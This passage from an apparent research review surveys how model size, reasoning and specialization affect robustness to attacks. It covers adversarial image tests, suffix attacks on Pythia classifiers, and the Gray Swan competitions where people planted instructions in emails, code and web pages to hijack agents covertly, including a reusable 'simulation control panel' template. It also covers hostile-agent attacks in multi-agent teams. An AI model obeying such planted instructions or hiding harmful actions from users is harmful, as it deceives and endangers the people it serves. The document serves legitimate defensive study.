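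The fit is loose. It predicts a success rate of about 42 percent against ResNet50, one of the smallest models, but the actual rate was nearly 50 percent. For the largest DINOv2 model, it predicts 20 percent, and the actual rate was 10.3 percent. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and two models trained on about 155 times as many did not quite match it.

Models trained to assign labels were fooled 34.3 percent of the time on average, compared with about 28 percent for models trained in other ways, such as by matching pictures to captions. A narrower training goal might make models more fragile, but the models trained on labels were also mostly smaller, which could explain much of the difference.

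These tests also resemble unfamiliar conditions more than a determined attack. Nobody searched for the alteration most likely to fool a particular model, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks for future work. A model that performs well with a strange color scheme may still fail when an attacker calculates the worst change to each pixel.

An earlier study of language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2024), did search for harmful inputs. It turned open Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into text classifiers and looked for ten tokens that would change a classifier's answer when added to the end of a text. On movie reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it worked more often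 against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach the same robustness, but used more computation overall because each example took more computation to process. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image classifiers. The tasks were fairly simple and the attacks all had the same form, so these results do not show that language models in general can become robust without losing accuracy.

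The protection also depended on where the attack appeared. Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers on attacks at the end of a text, then moved the attack slightly earlier or to the beginning. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attack moved slightly, but no model reliably withstood attacks at the beginning. Models trained to resist prompt injection had a similar weakness because they learned to refuse whichever request came second.

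At every model size, an attacker who doubled the computation spent on an attack gained more than a defender who doubled the computation spent on adversarial training. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage, but only if the trend continues well beyond the models they tested.

### Public competitions to hijack agents

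The largest tests of agents come from two competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company. In both, participants competed for cash prizes by trying to make agents do something forbidden. They did not know which developer's model they were attacking.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by nearly 2,000 people to attack 22 models in March and April 2025. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behavior. More capable models were somewhat harder to attack on average, with many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but its robustness did not improve to match. The models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates.

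*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. Participants placed instructions in material that an agent would read during a task, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

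The researchers compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so attacks succeeded somewhat less often against more capable models. With only 13 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30 percent of the time. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.74 to 0.29, so the results are compatible with capability protecting agents strongly, having no effect, or making them slightly easier to attack.

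Robustness seems to depend more on a model's developer than on its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85 percent on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. The Claude and GPT models had notably lower rates. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the rate fell from 1.3 percent for Haiku, the least capable model, to 1.0 percent for Sonnet and 0.5 percent for Opus. Greater capability could explain the drop, but the three models may also have had different safety training.

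Participants could choose which models to attack, and a few skilled people contributed many of the successes. To make the comparison more even, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model that could process them. These worked 2.5 percent of the time on Opus 4.5, 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53 percent on Qwen3 VL. Opus remained the most robust, while Gemini was no longer the worst. The selection contained more attacks that had beaten weaker models, which favors Opus, but this probably doesn't explain so large a lead.

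Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, but none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One attack template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. The most effective attacks thus exploit weaknesses that many developers' models share, so these weaknesses are unlikely to come from a quirk of one model's specialized training.

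A low attack success rate can still leave an agent exposed, because someone who can send it many emails may need only one success. In the main competition, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. However, they had more information than attackers normally would, including the conversation up to that point and the exact action they needed to cause.

### When better agents are easier to hijack

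In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) found the opposite pattern. They built teams of agents for five kinds of work, such as planning a trip or writing software. In their main test, one agent had secret instructions to persuade another to do something harmful. For most of the models, they also tried two simpler attacks that put a fixed command in the user's request or in a tool's output. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent.

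| Model | Hostile agent | Command in the request | Command in a tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 67.6 | 52.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 81.7 | 64.1 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.4 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | – | – |
| Mistral | 58.7 | 57.8 | 37.7 |
| Command-R | 48.6 | 35.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8 | 60.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 37.6 |

The hostile agent succeeded more often against the larger Llama model and GPT-4.1 than against their smaller versions. Models rated higher for the quality of their ordinary work also tended to be more vulnerable. But the hostile agent ran on the same model as the agents it attacked, so a better model also made the attacker more persuasive.

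Every model received the same fixed commands, so these results do not depend on the attacker's skill. The larger Llama model was still more vulnerable, by 12.1 points when the command was in the request and by 3.4 points when it was in a tool's output. The attacker's skill therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

A weak agent may also resist an attack simply because it cannot carry out the attacker's task. An attack succeeds only if the agent accepts the instruction and then completes the action:

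$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{accepts}) \times P(\text{completes} \mid \text{accepts})$$

Suppose a weak agent accepts 60 percent of malicious instructions but can complete only 30 percent of those it accepts. Attacks on it succeed 18 percent of the time. If a stronger agent accepts only 30 percent but can complete 95 percent of those, attacks on it succeed 28.5 percent of the time. The stronger agent looks more vulnerable, although it rejects malicious instructions more often. Researchers could check whether ability explains such a difference by having a legitimate user request the same actions and measuring how often each agent completes them.

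Zaremba and colleagues observed something like this in a single model. Their attacker tried to make the model answer arithmetic problems with seven times the correct result. When the model did very little reasoning, the attack failed, probably because the model could not follow the pattern. The attack worked more often with somewhat more reasoning, but its success rate fell toward zero with a lot of reasoning.

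Inability is less likely to explain the competition results, because those agents ran on leading models that could usually do what the attacker wanted. But the requirement to hide the attack may have affected the results, since an agent that obeyed the attacker but told the user about it counted as having resisted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply met the remaining criteria in about 53 percent of those cases. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met those criteria only 24 percent of the time.

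Nöther and colleagues also compared agents with different roles. Agents with narrow jobs, such as checking the weather or browsing, were harder to manipulate than agents that planned and delegated work, and were less effective as the hostile agent. The researchers suggest that a dangerous request seems out of place coming from a narrow agent, whereas a planner is expected to give orders. The agents had different instructions and tools but the same underlying model, so the finding concerns how work and access were divided, not specialized training.

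### Giving a model more time to reason

Comparing a model with itself at different settings avoids the differences between developers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks.

In one test, a model had to answer a question using a web page that contained both the right answer and planted instructions to write "COMPROMISED". More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. Arithmetic tests gave similar results, even when the attacker filled the prompt with many examples of the wrong behavior.

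Reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information. An attacker could often rephrase such a request as a general question that the rules did not clearly forbid, and longer reasoning cannot settle what an ambiguous rule was meant to cover. Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break content rules, and needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest reasoning level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

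Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They found a similar benefit from longer reasoning when they judged only the final answer. One model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35 percent of planted instructions to ignoring about 75 percent. The prompts told the models to ignore other instructions in the data, and the researchers attribute most of the improvement to models having more time to notice and follow that rule.

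The result reversed when they also examined the written reasoning. If each token has a small probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, and the tokens are independent, the chance that at least one of $L$ tokens does so is

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With an independent probability of $p = 0.0001$ per token, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 1 percent over 100 tokens and 80 percent over 16,000. Real tokens are not independent, but the measurements followed the same general trend. In one model, the share of reasoning texts free of prompt-injection content fell from about 90 percent to less than 20 percent as the token limit rose.

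How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked regardless of the final answer, but a model that writes out a planted instruction while deciding to ignore it may have done nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the prompt-injection result less concerning in practice.

Agents that call tools while they reason face a more direct risk, because a harmful call takes effect before the final answer. In a simulation, Phi-4-reasoning had no real tools and wrote its calls between special markers. The share of cases in which it avoided unsafe calls fell from 100 to about 87 percent as the token limit rose from 100 to 8,000. At 100 tokens, the model may have had little room to make any call, which could partly explain its perfect score.

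The competitions provide only limited evidence on reasoning. In the 2025 competition, reasoning slightly improved the robustness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but made almost no difference to o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks worked 30 percent of the time with reasoning and 35 percent without it. Most of the other models in their competition had reasoning switched off, so the results may understate how well those models can resist attacks.

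### Results from developers' system cards

Recent *system cards*, the reports developers publish on how they tested a new model, suggest that resistance to prompt injection has improved. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later card, notes a further improvement against instructions hidden in outside material.

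A Digital Applied (2026) blog post about the June card reports that attacks adapting to the model's responses succeeded against coding agents 0.41 percent of the time with Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 percent with the older Opus 4.8. These figures come from a secondary source and a different test than the competition, so comparing them with the 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 would be misleading.

Newer models did not improve on every measure. On coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, so at least one older model did better. The company testing the model has an interest in good results, although the Gray Swan benchmark is a partial outside check.

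The improvements show that a more capable model can be harder to attack, but greater capability may not be the cause. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks used against its models. A developer could train later models on similar attacks and improve their scores on tests that contain them. As with KataGo, higher scores would not show that those models withstand newly developed attacks.

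### What correlations can show about specialization

Correlations across models are weak evidence about specialization. A model can do well on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, through broad training, so a high score does not show that a developer optimized the model for a narrower goal. Almost all the agents in the competitions also ran on general-purpose models, so they varied little in specialization.

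One exception was Meta-SecAlign, the Llama model trained for security. Dziemian and colleagues include it among the open models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. Meta-SecAlign started from an older Llama model, and the other developers had their own defenses, so this result does not mean the security training failed.

Differences between developers can reverse the apparent effect of specialization. Suppose specialization raises the attack success rate from 1 to 2 percent for one company's model and from 8 to 9 percent for another's. If the first company sells only its specialized model and the second sells only its general one, a survey of products would show a rate of 2 percent for the specialized model and 8 percent for the general one. Specialization would look protective, although it made both companies' models easier to attack.

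Correlations can still be evidence against the claim that better performance always makes systems easier to attack. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to hijack than the weaker models in its family, and larger vision models were better at resisting altered images. But specialization could have created a weakness that further training then removed, and comparing finished models would not reveal either change.
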